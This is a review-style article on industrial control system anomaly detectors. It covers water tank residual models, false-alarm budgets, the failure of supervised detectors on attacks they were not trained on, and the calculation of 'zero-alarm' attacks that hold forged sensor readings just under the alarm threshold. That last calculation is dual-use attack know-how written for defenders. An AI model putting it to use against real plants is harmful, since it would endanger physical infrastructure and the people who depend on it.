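# Industrial anomaly detection under adaptive attack: known failures, stable baselines and human-paced adversaries

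## How industrial anomaly detectors work and what they assume

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the sensors, controllers, actuators and software that run a physical process, such as water supply, power generation or chemical production. It belongs to operational technology (OT), the computing equipment that monitors or controls physical machinery, as opposed to office IT. An industrial anomaly detector is a program that compares data from an ICS with a record or model of normal operation (the baseline) and raises an alarm when the difference is too large.

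Process industries have used anomaly detectors for decades to find failing sensors and sticking valves. Security researchers later adopted them to find attackers, and the discovery of Stuxnet in 2010 gave them a strong reason to do so. Stuxnet was a computer worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers and hid the changes from plant operators. Unlike a sticking valve, an attacker can learn how the detector works and adapt to it.

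### A water tank and its detector

A simple control system might consist of a water tank with a level sensor, a controller and a pump. The sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to the controller, usually a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC). The PLC switches the pump on to add water when the level is low and switches it off when the level is high. Water drains through an outlet at the bottom, the level changes, the sensor sends a new reading, and the loop repeats.

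Physics supplies a check on all this, because water that enters the tank has to go somewhere. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, write the balance for a tank in SWaT, a small working water treatment plant built for experiments (a testbed), in steps of one second:

height(k+1) = height(k) + (inflow(k) − outflow(k)) / area of the base

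Suppose the tank's base measures 2 square metres, the pump delivers 2 litres a second and the outlet is shut. The level should then rise by one millimetre a second, so if it is 0.5 m now, it should be 0.501 m a second later. If the sensor instead reports 0.1 m, the difference between the predicted and reported levels, called the residual, is about 0.4 m, which no pump or leak could cause. Urbina and colleagues tried such an attack, forging a reading of 0.1 m while the real level was 0.5 m. The PLC kept filling the tank towards overflow, but the residual jumped far above the alarm threshold as soon as the forgery began.

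The check is only as good as its input data, which depend on where the detector is connected. A plant typically has a field network, which joins sensors and actuators to the PLCs, and a supervisory network, which joins the PLCs to one another and to the control room. The supervisory network is easier to monitor because its switches usually have a port that copies the traffic. To read the traffic on SWaT's field network, Urbina and colleagues first had to work out an unpublished vendor format that carried raw numbers without units. But a detector on the supervisory network gets data about the tank only through the PLC, so its owner has to trust the PLC. Stuxnet exploited this trust by making the infected PLC send harmful speed commands to the equipment that drove the plant's rotors while reporting normal values to the control centre.

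Urbina and colleagues worked out which attacks a detector on the field network can still detect, depending on which components are trusted. If any two of the sensor, the PLC and the actuator are uncompromised, an attack on the third leaves evidence. Uncompromised sensors alone are nearly enough, because they register the effects of whatever the PLC and the actuator do. The exception is a "zero-dynamics" attack, possible only in certain plants, in which a manipulated actuator changes the process without affecting the sensor readings. If only the actuator or only the PLC is trustworthy, false readings can make harmful commands look justified, and the detector may have nothing to detect.

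### From sensor reading to alarm

Most detectors follow the same steps, whatever mathematics they use. Engineers collect data from normal operation and fit a model to it. The model scores each new observation, and a score above a threshold raises an alarm. A person then decides how to respond.

The model can come from equations, as with the tank, or from recorded data. A model that uses only past water levels can capture the usual rise and fall, while one that also uses the pump commands can predict when the level should reverse. Urbina and colleagues found that models with both commands and readings detect attacks better. Some detectors score each instant on its own, such as the chi-squared detector, which compares the squared, scaled residual with a threshold. Others, such as the cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector, keep a running total of deviations.

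*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) gives a procedure for setting the threshold of both detectors. The designer chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, then derives the threshold from that rate and the plant's dynamics and noise. The calculation uses no information about attacks.

In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011), Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues fitted a CUSUM detector to a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical reactor that control engineers have long used as a benchmark. They ran the simulation ten thousand times without an attack, for 40 simulated hours each time, to learn how far readings normally deviate from the model. They then counted false alarms at various thresholds and chose high ones, which gave no false alarms in a further thousand attack-free runs. With thresholds this high, though,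 the detector could take a couple of hours to flag an attack.

An operator who sees a large residual on the tank cannot tell from the score alone whether the sensor has failed, the pump has failed, or somebody has forged a reading.

### Four families of detector

Fault signatures are the most direct approach. Engineers write down what each known fault looks like in the data (the pump command is "on" but the flow stays at zero), or they train a classifier on labelled examples, and the detector checks for a match. A match also tells the operator which fault to look for.

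Physics-based residuals don't need such a list. In the tank example, any event that makes the readings depart from the predicted level produces a residual, even if no engineer anticipated it. However, Cárdenas and colleagues point out that for most industrial processes a model from first principles is hard to develop and hard to justify economically, so engineers commonly estimate a simpler linear model from plant data.

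Learned models of normal go further and dispense with equations altogether. The older ones are statistical, such as principal component analysis, which process engineers had established by the early 1990s. It finds a few combinations of readings that account for most of the ordinary variation and flags observations that do not fit them. Newer ones are neural networks, including the autoencoder, a reconstruction-based detector. Engineers train it to reproduce normal data and treat a large reproduction error as an anomaly. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, grants that there is a real case for these methods because they capture nonlinear and time-dependent patterns that simpler projections miss.

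Network-traffic detectors monitor messages rather than the water itself. Their baseline records which machines communicate, by which protocol and how often, so an unfamiliar laptop sending commands to the PLC stands out. But an attacker who already controls the level sensor or the PLC can send false values in well-formed messages, from the right address and at the usual times. Urbina and colleagues conclude that traffic patterns alone will not reveal this attack.

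### From accidents to attacks

Residual methods come from fault detection, a branch of control engineering that has studied failing equipment for more than four decades. Murguia and Ruths write that "attacks can be regarded as induced faults in the system", so it is reasonable to look for attacks with the tools that find faults. They also acknowledge the limitation that fault detection had concentrated on faults with specific structures, such as a constant bias in a sensor or random errors that follow a known distribution.

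The quickest statistical tests for a fault compute how much more likely the latest observations are under the fault than under normal operation. This requires a probability distribution for faulty data. Engineers can estimate one for a type of sensor that has failed many times before, but not for an attack, because the attacker may send any sequence of readings and change it halfway through. Murguia and Ruths, and Cárdenas and colleagues before them, therefore dropped the likelihood ratio and measured only how far the observations were from normal.

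That repair eliminates the list of faults but adds the assumption that anything that harms the plant will also move the readings far from the prediction. An attacker can deliberately keep the readings close to the prediction, while nothing keeps a failing sensor's readings there. Blakely writes that "an adversary is not a fault" and contrasts a sticking valve with a disturbance designed to stay within the plant's ordinary range.

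Engineers also add backup sensors and controllers with random faults in mind. They expect faults to be mostly independent, so that two devices will rarely fail together. Each stage of SWaT has a second PLC that takes over if the first one fails. Urbina and colleagues forged a high pH reading, which made the water look less acidic than it was and kept an acid pump running. The spare PLC neither prevented nor detected the attack. A spare that receives the same forged reading has no better information than the first PLC.

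Network-traffic detectors come from IT security. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed that break-ins involve abnormal use of a computer and so could be detected by looking for it. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) criticized researchers for extending this idea from single computers to whole networks with little change. They questioned nine assumptions behind this work.

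Researchers assumed that attacks were rare, but on one arbitrarily chosen day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside machines each scanned at least 25,000 of its addresses, and the resulting attempts outnumbered the site's successful incoming connections by more than two to one. They also assumed that anomalies were malicious, but in a study of one computer science department, the network anomalies came from a broadcast storm, a malfunctioning node, a new protocol and a graduate student's project. Finally, they assumed that they could get training data free of attacks, that traffic would not change, and that busy administrators could interpret whatever the detector flagged.

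These complaints seem at first to apply less to a waterworks than to an office. Cárdenas and colleagues observe that control networks have a fixed layout, few protocols, servers that rarely change and regular patterns of communication, which should make anomaly detection easier. This answers the complaint about changing traffic fairly well, but not the one about training data. Researchers believe that Stuxnet was in circulation for more than a year before anyone discovered it, and an infected plant that recorded its baseline during that time would have included the attack in it.

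### Three assumptions

Three assumptions run through these methods, and designers do not always state them.

The first assumption is that every event worth an alarm is a known type of failure, one that the designers listed, modelled or included in the training data. This is reasonable for accidents. A valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and maintenance records show how often each happens. Installing a detector for these failures does not cause the valve to fail in a new way.

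A baseline is stable if normal operation produces data with the same statistical pattern after training as during it. A threshold that gave three false alarms a day last year will then give about three a day this year. Many continuous plants come close to this for long periods. Blakely's procedure classed 96.4% of segments in a sodium test loop's operating record as steady state. Physics-based models also need stability, though less of it. Cárdenas and colleagues linearised the reactor's equations around its usual operating point, and the approximation is good only near that point. Where accidents are the only concern, nobody is deliberately causing the baseline to change, and an outdated baseline leads to false alarms, missed faults and a round of retraining.

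Under the human-paced adversary assumption, enough time passes between the first detectable sign of an attack and the damage for the detector to raise an alarm and for people to notice it, understand it and act. The attacker also does not change course faster than people can follow. All four detector families depend on this assumption whenever they end in an alarm and leave the response to a person. Cárdenas and colleagues come close to stating it. In one of their simulations, a forged pressure reading took about 20 hours to bring the reactor to an unsafe pressure, and they remark that in slow processes the operators may have time to see that something is odd and step in. They accepted slow detection partly for this reason.

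The assumption suits accidents in slow processes, where a fault develops regardless of what the operators do. But the 20 hours are specific to the reactor and can't be generalized to attackers. Urbina and colleagues note that a power grid can move towards a critical state almost immediately, whereas a reactor that grows bacteria may take days.

The first two assumptions weigh differently on the four families:

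| Family | Known failure modes | Stable baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fault signatures | Essential: an unlisted event has no signature to match | Moderate: the same fault can look different under new operating conditions |
| Physics-based residuals | Partial: no list, but harm must produce a residual that the score registers | Moderate: physical laws persist, but fitted parameters and noise levels may change |
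| Learned models of normal | Partial: no list, but harm must look unlike the training data | Essential: the training data are the only definition of normal |
| Network-traffic detectors | Partial: the attack must alter the traffic | Essential, though control networks change less than office networks |

### False alarms and base rates

Gates and Taylor found that researchers often treated false-positive rates well above 1% as acceptable. Blakely converts false-positive rates into a workload. A detector that makes one decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% produces about 29. Each plant decides how many false alarms its operators can handle, and that maximum is its false-alarm budget.

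The conversion depends on how often each detector produces a score and how many detectors there are. One neural detector in Blakely's study produced about one score for every twenty from the others, so the same 0.1% would mean roughly one false alarm a week. If a plant ran fifty detectors, each producing a score every 30 seconds with a 0.1% false-positive rate, the control room would receive about 144 false alarms a day.

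Then there is the question of how many alarms are genuine, which turns on how rare attacks are. Leaving this out of account is what statisticians call the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through its consequences for computer security. He imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Only 20 records in a million then belong to an intrusion. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are genuine is

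P(intrusion | alarm) = P(I) × D / [P(I) × D + (1 − P(I)) × F]

where P(I) is the share of records that belong to an intrusion (here 0.00002), D the detection rate per record and F the false-positive rate. Even with a perfect detection rate and an F of 0.1%, about 2% of alarms are genuine. To get that share up to two thirds, F has to fall to one in 100,000. Improving D hardly helps. Axelsson's input figures are assumptions, as he says himself, but the conclusion survives large changes in them so long as attacks stay rare.

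The tank example shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the tank suffers one two-hour attack a year, and the detector flags all 240 attacked samples. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would also produce about 1,050 false alarms in the year. If these come singly, the operator gets roughly a thousand false alarms for one real attack, even though a tolerable-looking 19% or so of the flagged samples are genuine. The operator may have checked several hundred false alarms before the attack begins. Axelsson expected people in this position to learn to ignore the alarm.

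### What an attacker may know and control

Claims about a detector's strength mean little without a description of the attacker. A black-box attacker knows nothing about how the detector works internally and can at most observe its responses. A white-box attacker has the model, its parameters and the alarm threshold. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example recordings of the plant's data and the type of model but not its settings. For the tank, a white-box attacker could calculate the level the detector expects next and how far a false reading can stray from it without raising an alarm, while a black-box attacker would have to guess.

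An attacker can know the plant without knowing the detector. Blakely grades adversaries by how much they know about the plant. One knows only the normal range of each reading, while another also knows the physics and how the readings depend on one another. None of them knows the detector, and Blakely says that an attacker who could query it would be stronger.

The attacker's assumed control over sensors also varies. Cárdenas and colleagues gave their attacker the exact linear model, the detector's parameters and the control commands, and compared an attacker who had compromised only the pressure sensor with one who had compromised all three sensors they studied. They concede that this much knowledge may be unrealistic in some settings, but they assumed it because a plant that stays safe against this attacker should also stay safe against weaker ones.

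A detector's measured detection rate can depend entirely on which attacks are used to test it. Urbina and colleagues launched several random attacks on SWaT, and their stateful test, which keeps a running total of deviations, detected 100% of the attacks. They note that the rate would have been 0% if they had used only the stealthy attacks they also designed.

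## Detectors built from lists of known faults and attacks

Engineers often list the ways a plant can fail long before anyone builds a detector for it. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they record how each piece of equipment can fail, how the failure would affect the process and what signs it would produce. For the water tank, they might note that the level sensor can freeze, so that its reading stays constant while water flows in. They can turn each entry almost directly into a detector rule and use the same analysis to find attacks for testing a detector.

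Some known failures are hard to put into a rule, so engineers collect labelled recordings or simulations of them in a fault library. The Tennessee Eastman simulation comes with 20 preset disturbances, including the loss of a feed and a sticking cooling-water valve. Security researchers build similar collections by attacking a testbed and labelling the data it records. They then train a supervised classifier, a program that finds differences between the labelled attacks and the normal samples and uses them to sort new data.

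A detector's settings can also depend on a list of known faults or attacks, which is harder to notice. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) sets the alarm threshold of each comparison classifier at the value that scored best on labelled traffic. Detectors trained only on normal data can have the same dependence. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) describes one called MinMax, which records the highest and lowest normal value of each reading and widens that range by an adjustable margin. A researcher with labelled attacks can choose the margin that best separates them from normal data, but a plant that has never recorded an attack cannot.

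The choice of features matters in a similar way. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes how researchers at RWTH Aachen University compared ways to convert continuous readings, such as a tank level, into a few discrete values. The method with the highest overall accuracy did not catch the largest share of attacks. The researchers could find this out only because they had labeled benchmark data.

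### Why familiar attacks are easy to detect

The most widely used dataset for supervised detectors comes from a miniature gas pipeline with a pump, a release valve and a pressure sensor. It contains 274,628 network packets, about 22% of which belong to attacks of 35 types. Researchers usually shuffle the packets, train on 80% and test on the rest. The training data then contains about 48,000 attack packets, or nearly 1,400 per type on average, so almost every attack in the test closely resembles ones used in training. Wolsing and colleagues trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) this way. It detected 98.7% of attack packets, and 99.8% of its alarms were genuine.

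A classifier can get a high score on known attacks without a usable model of normal operation, because it only has to separate the normal samples from the listed attacks. The training data doesn't determine where the boundary should lie away from those samples. Suppose that every labelled attack forges a tank level of 0.1 m, while normal levels stay between 0.4 m and 0.8 m. The rule "anything below 0.2 m is an attack" would score 100%. It would also miss a forged level of 0.9 m, and a test drawn from the same list would not show this because it contains no such attack.

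### Leaving attacks out of the training data

By 2022, papers on industrial detectors were reporting detection rates above 99%. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested whether such rates would hold for attacks missing from the training data. They took three detectors first published in 2018: a random forest, a support vector machine (which draws a boundary between classes) and a BLSTM (a neural network that processes sequences of packets in both directions). For each of the 35 attack types in the gas pipeline data, they removed every example from training, retrained the detectors and measured what share of that type's packets each one still flagged. They did the same for each of the seven categories of attack types.

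Kus and colleagues report that detection rates fell to between 3.2% and 14.7% for some attack types, and their results for whole categories include a lower one. The random forest detected 97.8% of packets that maliciously changed control parameters when it had trained on such packets, and 2.2% when it had not. For malicious commands that switched devices on or off, the BLSTM's detection rate fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. The share of alarms that were genuine hardly changed, so an operator would have had no hint that anything was wrong.

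The random forest and the BLSTM still detected practically all packets in one category left out of the training data, attacks that use unusual Modbus function codes. Modbus is a common industrial protocol, and a function code tells a device what kind of operation to perform. The detectors seem to have succeeded because the scanning attacks, which stayed in the training data, use such codes too.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Kus and colleagues trained each detector on normal traffic and a single category, then tested it on the others. After training only on crude forgeries of the pressure reading, the random forest detected 55.0% of the more careful forgeries. Adding the five other categories to the training data, still without the careful forgeries, raised this only to 55.8%. The random forest therefore detected the careful forgeries mostly because they resembled the crude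 ones, rather than through a general ability to recognise anomalies.

Detectors trained on some attacks can miss others in the same category. Three attack types in the crude category send random pressure values. Two of them send impossible values, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, while the third mostly stays within the normal range, with values such as 7.52. Training on the impossible values did not help the detectors find the plausible ones, although the reverse worked fairly well for the random forest.

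The study covers three detectors and one dataset. Kus and colleagues had wanted to include more detectors, but they could not obtain code for those in four other papers, and attempts to rebuild them did not reproduce the published results. The experiment also tested only supervised detectors, so it provides little evidence about those trained purely on normal data.

### What later tests found

Wolsing and colleagues returned to the gas pipeline data in 2024 and varied the number of attack examples while keeping the normal data constant. With only 5,000 attack packets in training, the random forest's detection rate per packet fell from 98.7% to about 44%. A working plant is unlikely to have close to 5,000 labelled attack packets of its own. The number of examples needed varied greatly by attack. Three were enough for an attack that used an otherwise unused function code, while the detection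 rate for a forged sensor reading kept rising roughly in line with the number of examples.

Tests on office networks gave similar results. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (2025), two supervised neural networks detected far fewer attacks when the attack type was new to them, while a model trained only on harmless traffic held up better.

Newer industrial detectors have done much better on unlisted attacks, mostly by relying less on the list. *CITADEL* (2026) detects jamming of industrial wireless networks by combining a classifier for known attacks with a model that flags signals unlike its training data. It detected 97.1% of the anomalies across 15 scenarios kept out of training, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. This is a counter-example to the 2022 result, although all the scenarios were forms of jamming, so the unknown attacks were new variants of a known type.

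*ProvICS* (2026) used no attack examples in training. It trained three autoencoders on normal data, one each for activity on the computers and controllers, network messages and physical readings. Individually they detected 24, 22 and 17 of 32 attack phases, and together they detected all 32. The combined system had a false-positive rate of 1.4% of one-minute windows, or about 20 false alarms a day if the windows do not overlap.

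### Thirty-six attacks on a water plant

The list of attacks matters even for a detector that never trains on it, because researchers use it to test whether the detector works. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues' *SoK* (2023) reviews 609 papers published up to 2021. The most common datasets are from a gas pipeline and the SWaT water treatment testbed. One or both appear in 20.4% of all the papers, and in most of those that used public data. Five papers in six tested on a single dataset.

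SWaT's widely used recording covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks, which researchers designed by hand. *MTS-DVGAN* (2023) reports that 26 of them manipulate one sensor or actuator in one stage of the plant, and only six involve several stages. *DAICS* (2020) describes two that aim to overflow a tank. One opens a valve for 15 minutes, and the other lowers a reported water level by half a millimetre a second for seven minutes. Most of the 36 attacks are fairly conspicuous because the attackers usually did not hide the effects of their commands, according to *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019). The attackers also did not repeat any attack, so Lamberts and colleagues consider the data nearly useless for measuring how reliably a detector finds a particular kind of attack.

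The labels also have problems, and even the number of attacks in SWaT is uncertain. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019) counts 41, while *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) covers 36 and could use the labels for the attacked component in only 33 of them. In one of the other three, the named component matched no channel in the data.

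Label timing is a more general difficulty. As *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) explains, SWaT's labels mark an attack from its launch, even if the plant's behaviour changes only later. A detector therefore loses points for raising no alarm while the readings are still normal. It may lose more for raising one after the attack, when the plant is still recovering but the data are already labelled normal.

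The label "attack" also covers very different events. In *Between Zeros and Ones*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) sorted one-minute windows from SWaT and two other testbeds by the shape of the signal, such as a sudden jump, a slow trend or a repeating pattern. Readings in SWaT typically jumped less during attacks than in normal operation, because many attacks froze them, while readings in HAI, a testbed that combines several industrial processes, jumped more during attacks. A detector tuned to look for sudden jumps might therefore do well on HAI and badly on SWaT.

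Kampourakis and colleagues then trained a random forest on the SWaT windows. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged 85.4% across classes when it only had to separate attacks from normal operation. When it also had to tell the shapes apart, the average fell to 37.8%. They caution that the second task is harder and its labels are rough, so the fall does not prove that the detector was missing attacks. But it suggests that a good score for detecting attacks is weak evidence that the alarms would help an operator identify what was happening.

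### From 36 attacks to 117,960 rules

One way to extend a short list of attacks is to generate more automatically. *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2022) notes that an exhaustive dictionary of attacks on a complex process is hard to write, and suggests that automatically generated attacks could help to fill one. In *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*, Umer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) generated 117,960 attack rules from SWaT's original 36 attacks.

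They used association rule mining, a technique that retailers use to find products that customers buy together. First they reduced the plant to 15 on/off attributes: valves open or closed, pumps on or off, and flows above or below a cut-off. The program then searched the attack recording for combinations that occurred together often enough and turned them into rules of the form "if X, then Y". The confidence of a rule is

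confidence(X → Y) = share of rows with both X and Y / share of rows with X

If X holds in 1,000 rows and Y also holds in 990 of them, the confidence is 99%.

This produced 835,020 rules, most of which described ordinary operation, because an attack on one part of the plant leaves the others running normally. To remove these, Umer and colleagues mined the seven normal days for rules that always held and deleted every attack rule that was also among them, which left 117,960. They then searched recordings of normal operation for the remaining combinations and found 2.56% of them in the 2015 data.

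Finally, they tried 24 of the rules on the running plant for two to seven minutes each. Nineteen had a visible effect, such as a rising tank level or an overdose of chemicals, and two had none. In the other three cases, the plant was already in the state that the rule described, so a detector that used such rules as signatures would raise alarms during normal operation. The sample is small, but three in 24 is a larger share than 2.56%.

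The 117,960 rules are much less varied than their number suggests. Fifteen on/off attributes allow only 2¹⁵, or 32,768, complete combinations, so many of the rules must describe overlapping states of the plant. Two of the 24 live trials used the same six conditions, with a different one in the "then" position, and both made the raw water tank fill up.

The mining adds combinations that span several stages, which were rare in the original list. But most of the extra examples are the same kinds of attack as those already on the list, because Umer and colleagues set out to find other ways of reaching the original attackers' goals, and because their attributes limit what the rules can express. The attributes don't include tank levels, so no rule can represent the attack that lowered a reported level by half a millimetre a second. They record only on/off states at one instant, so the rules can't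 represent a replay attack or a well-timed sequence of commands either.

Random examples did not solve the problem either in *usfAD Based Effective Unknown Attack Detection Focused IDS Framework* (2024), which labelled uniformly random data as attacks and trained supervised classifiers on it. The classifiers were ineffective at detecting unknown attacks.

### "Unknown" attacks in a second plant

A plant with no attack data might borrow another plant's list of known attacks. *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, 2026) tested this with a gas pipeline system and a water storage tank. In one of four tasks, the labelled data came from the gas system and contained normal traffic and denial-of-service attacks. The detector had to find forged sensor readings in traffic from the water system.

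The two systems record different quantities, so Wang first uses principal component analysis to reduce each plant's data to the same number of dimensions. The method groups similar samples into clusters and pairs each cluster from the new plant with the nearest one from the old plant. It then learns a shared representation that brings paired samples close together while keeping the old plant's attacks apart from its normal traffic. A classifier trained on the old plant's labels can then label the new plant's data. The transfer works only if attacks in the new plant end up nearer to the old plant's attacks than to the old plant's normal traffic, which is not guaranteed.

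*Medoid Prototype Alignment for Cross-Plant Unknown Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026), also by Wang, presents a variant that aligns one representative sample (a medoid) from each cluster instead of all the paired samples. Its average accuracy (0.843) and F1 score (0.838) match the averages of the first paper's four results, and the comparison methods' scores also match, so the two papers are best counted as one experiment.

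In that experiment, accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.87 and F1 from 0.80 to 0.86. Five ordinary classifiers reached accuracies of only 0.29 to 0.55, which suggests that a list of attacks does not carry over to another plant without such adaptation. However, the accuracy and F1 scores together imply that roughly a third or more of the test samples were attacks, far more than a real plant would have. The scores also do not show how many of the errors were false alarms. If half of the errors in the first task were false alarms, the false-positive rate would be about 16%.

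The new plant does not need to supply labels, but the unlabelled traffic that Wang uses for the adaptation already contains the attack, and the algorithm then labels that same traffic. The attack is "unknown" in the sense that it is unlabelled in the new plant and belongs to a different category from the labelled attacks in the old one. This could help a plant that suspects an intrusion somewhere in its records, but it does not test whether the detector can catch an attack that first appears after it has gone into service.

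### The case for lists

Most faults in a plant have happened before, and a list of known faults can catch them with little effort. For example, a rule that flags a pump that is "on" without any flow needs no training data. Rules like this can also catch some attacks. Wolsing and colleagues remark that a simple rule should easily catch the unused function code that their random forest had learned from three examples.

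Lists can also keep false alarms low. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which signatures are highly precise on known attacks but fail on new ones, while anomaly detectors can find new attacks but raise more false alarms. Kus and colleagues got fewer false alarms when they trained their random forest on a single attack category instead of all seven. The share of normal packets it classified correctly rose from 99.8% to 100%. In the gas pipeline data, misclassifying 0.2% of normal packets would produce about 430 false alarms.

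A detector built from a list names the fault or attack when it raises an alarm, and operators need that name because different events call for different responses. Kampourakis and colleagues give the example of a slamming valve, which may require an immediate shutdown, and a slowly shifting sensor, which may only need recalibration over several hours. A detector can also provide an explanation without a list. *GeCos Replacing Experts* points out that expert-written systems take too much manual work at each plant, and presents a detector that derives a readable model from records of normal operation. This detector performed about as well as the experts' rules.

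These advantages depend on an up-to-date list, since a fault may look different after a product change, and on data in which the listed event is visible. In *Binary Image-Based Intrusion Detection for Operational Technology Networks* (2026), a classifier for Modbus traffic detected more than 94% of samples for most of the attack types it had trained on, but only 7.9% of replay samples. It also flagged 5.9% of normal traffic. A replayed message is a copy of a normal one, so even a correct label gives a classifier very little to learn from.

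## Alarm thresholds and the damage that fits beneath them

A residual detector works without a list of attacks, but it needs an alarm threshold and treats everything below that threshold as noise. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep forging readings with errors too small to raise an alarm. For simple plants, engineers can calculate how much damage this attacker could do.

### The residual of a linear plant

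The calculation uses a more general version of the tank model, with several sensors and with noise. Let x be the plant's state (the levels, temperatures and other quantities that determine what it does next), u the control commands and y the sensor readings. A linear plant obeys

x(k+1) = F x(k) + G u(k) + v(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + η(k)

F describes how the state changes on its own, G how the commands change it, and C how the sensors measure it. Random noise enters the process as v and the sensor readings as η. For the water tank, x is the level and F is 1, because water stays in the tank unless something removes it.

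The detector has only the noisy readings, so it keeps an estimate x̂ of the state. A common way to do this is a Kalman filter, which predicts the readings, computes the residual r and uses it to correct the estimate:

r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k)

x̂(k+1) = F x̂(k) + G u(k) + L r(k)

The gain L sets how far a surprising reading moves the estimate. The filter's designer picks the L that minimizes the average squared error, so noisy sensors get a low gain.

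Now let e = x − x̂ be the estimation error. Subtracting the filter's equation from the plant's gives

e(k+1) = F e(k) − L r(k) + v(k)

This holds whether or not the readings are genuine, so an attacker who controls the readings controls r and, through r, the error. Because the controller bases its commands on the estimate, a large error makes it issue commands for a state the plant is not in.

### How the false-alarm rate sets the threshold

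Without an attack, the residual averages zero and varies with a covariance matrix Σ, which engineers can calculate from the model. The chi-squared detector computes the score

z = r′ Σ⁻¹ r

and raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold. For one sensor, z is simply the square of the residual measured in standard deviations. If the noise is Gaussian, z follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is m, the number of sensors. The designer chooses a false-alarm rate and looks up the value that z exceeds that often. One sensor and a rate of 1% give 6.63, the square of 2.58 standard deviations. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025), a study of water networks, uses the same formula but starts from the average time between false alarms. A false alarm every 100 samples again gives 6.63.

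The CUSUM detector accumulates the scores:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k) − b)

The detector raises an alarm and resets S to zero when S exceeds a threshold τ. The bias b is an allowance for ordinary noise. Murguia and Ruths prove that S stays bounded in normal operation if b is larger than m. With a smaller b, S climbs even without an attack and eventually causes a false alarm, however high τ is.

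No exact formula links τ to the false-alarm rate. Murguia and Ruths therefore divide the range from 0 to τ into small cells, calculate the probability of moving from each cell to every other in one step, and use these probabilities to find the average number of steps S takes to pass τ. The false-alarm rate is one divided by that number. They tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors. With b = 6 and a target of 2%, it gave τ = 4.10, and the simulated rate was 2.02%. At a target of 25%, the simulated rates were about 20%.

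### A small error that never changes sign

In normal operation the residual is positive about as often as it is negative, so its effects on the estimate largely cancel. Squaring the residual removes its sign, so the score z does not show whether these effects are cancelling. An attacker can therefore push the estimate in the same direction at every step while keeping z below the threshold. Murguia and Ruths call attacks that never raise an alarm "zero-alarm attacks".

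Take a plant with one state and one sensor, where C = 1, F = 0.9, L = 0.5, the residual's variance is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 1%. The attacker reports readings that are too low and holds the residual at −2.58, so that z sits at the threshold of 6.63. Leaving out the process noise,

e(k+1) = 0.9 e(k) + 0.5 × 2.58

Each step adds 1.29 to the error, while a tenth of the existing error decays. The error stops growing at about 12.9, where the two amounts are equal. It reaches 8.4 after 10 steps and 90% of its final value after 22. In normal operation this filter's error has a standard deviation of about 0.75, so the final hidden error is about 17 times as large.

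A CUSUM detector with b = 1.2 leaves less room. The attacker can hold z at 1.2 indefinitely, since each step then adds 1.2 to S and subtracts 1.2 again. That corresponds to a residual of 1.10 and a hidden error of about 5.5. The general rule for this plant is

largest steady error = L × √(limit on z) / (1 − F)

where the limit on z is the threshold for the chi-squared detector and b for CUSUM.

The attacker can also use up the gap between S and τ with one large push at the start. If τ were 10 and S were 0, the push could add about 1.7 to the error, but this contribution would fall below 0.2 within 22 steps. The value of τ therefore has no effect on the steady error.

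The choice of false-alarm rate affects the chi-squared detector in the example as follows, with one sample every 30 seconds:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Threshold on z | Hidden steady error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 576 | 1.64 | 6.4 |
| 1% | 29 | 6.63 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 10.83 | 16.5 |
| 0.035% | 1 | 12.8 | 17.9 |

Lowering the threshold is a poor defence, because halving the hidden error from 12.9 would give the plant 576 false alarms a day. Raising it enough to cut false alarms from 29 a day to one increases the hidden error by only about 40%.

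With CUSUM, the designer can reduce false alarms by raising τ and still limit the steady error to 5.5, but attackers who do not try to avoid an alarm are then detected more slowly. Lowering b helps only a little, because b must stay above 1 in this example, so the hidden error cannot fall below 5. Murguia and Ruths also warn that when b is close to its minimum, a small change in the residual, or a small mistake in modelling it, can make S grow. A plant whose normal operation drifts would then get false alarms.

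For plants with more sensors, Murguia and Ruths find that the chi-squared detector's limit is √(α/b) times CUSUM's, where α is the chi-squared threshold. With two sensors, b near its minimum and false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, the factor is 1.5 to 2.1. They give it as "at least two times", apparently without taking the square root. In their reactor simulation, where b was twice its minimum, the factor was only 1.28.

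### What the attacker must know

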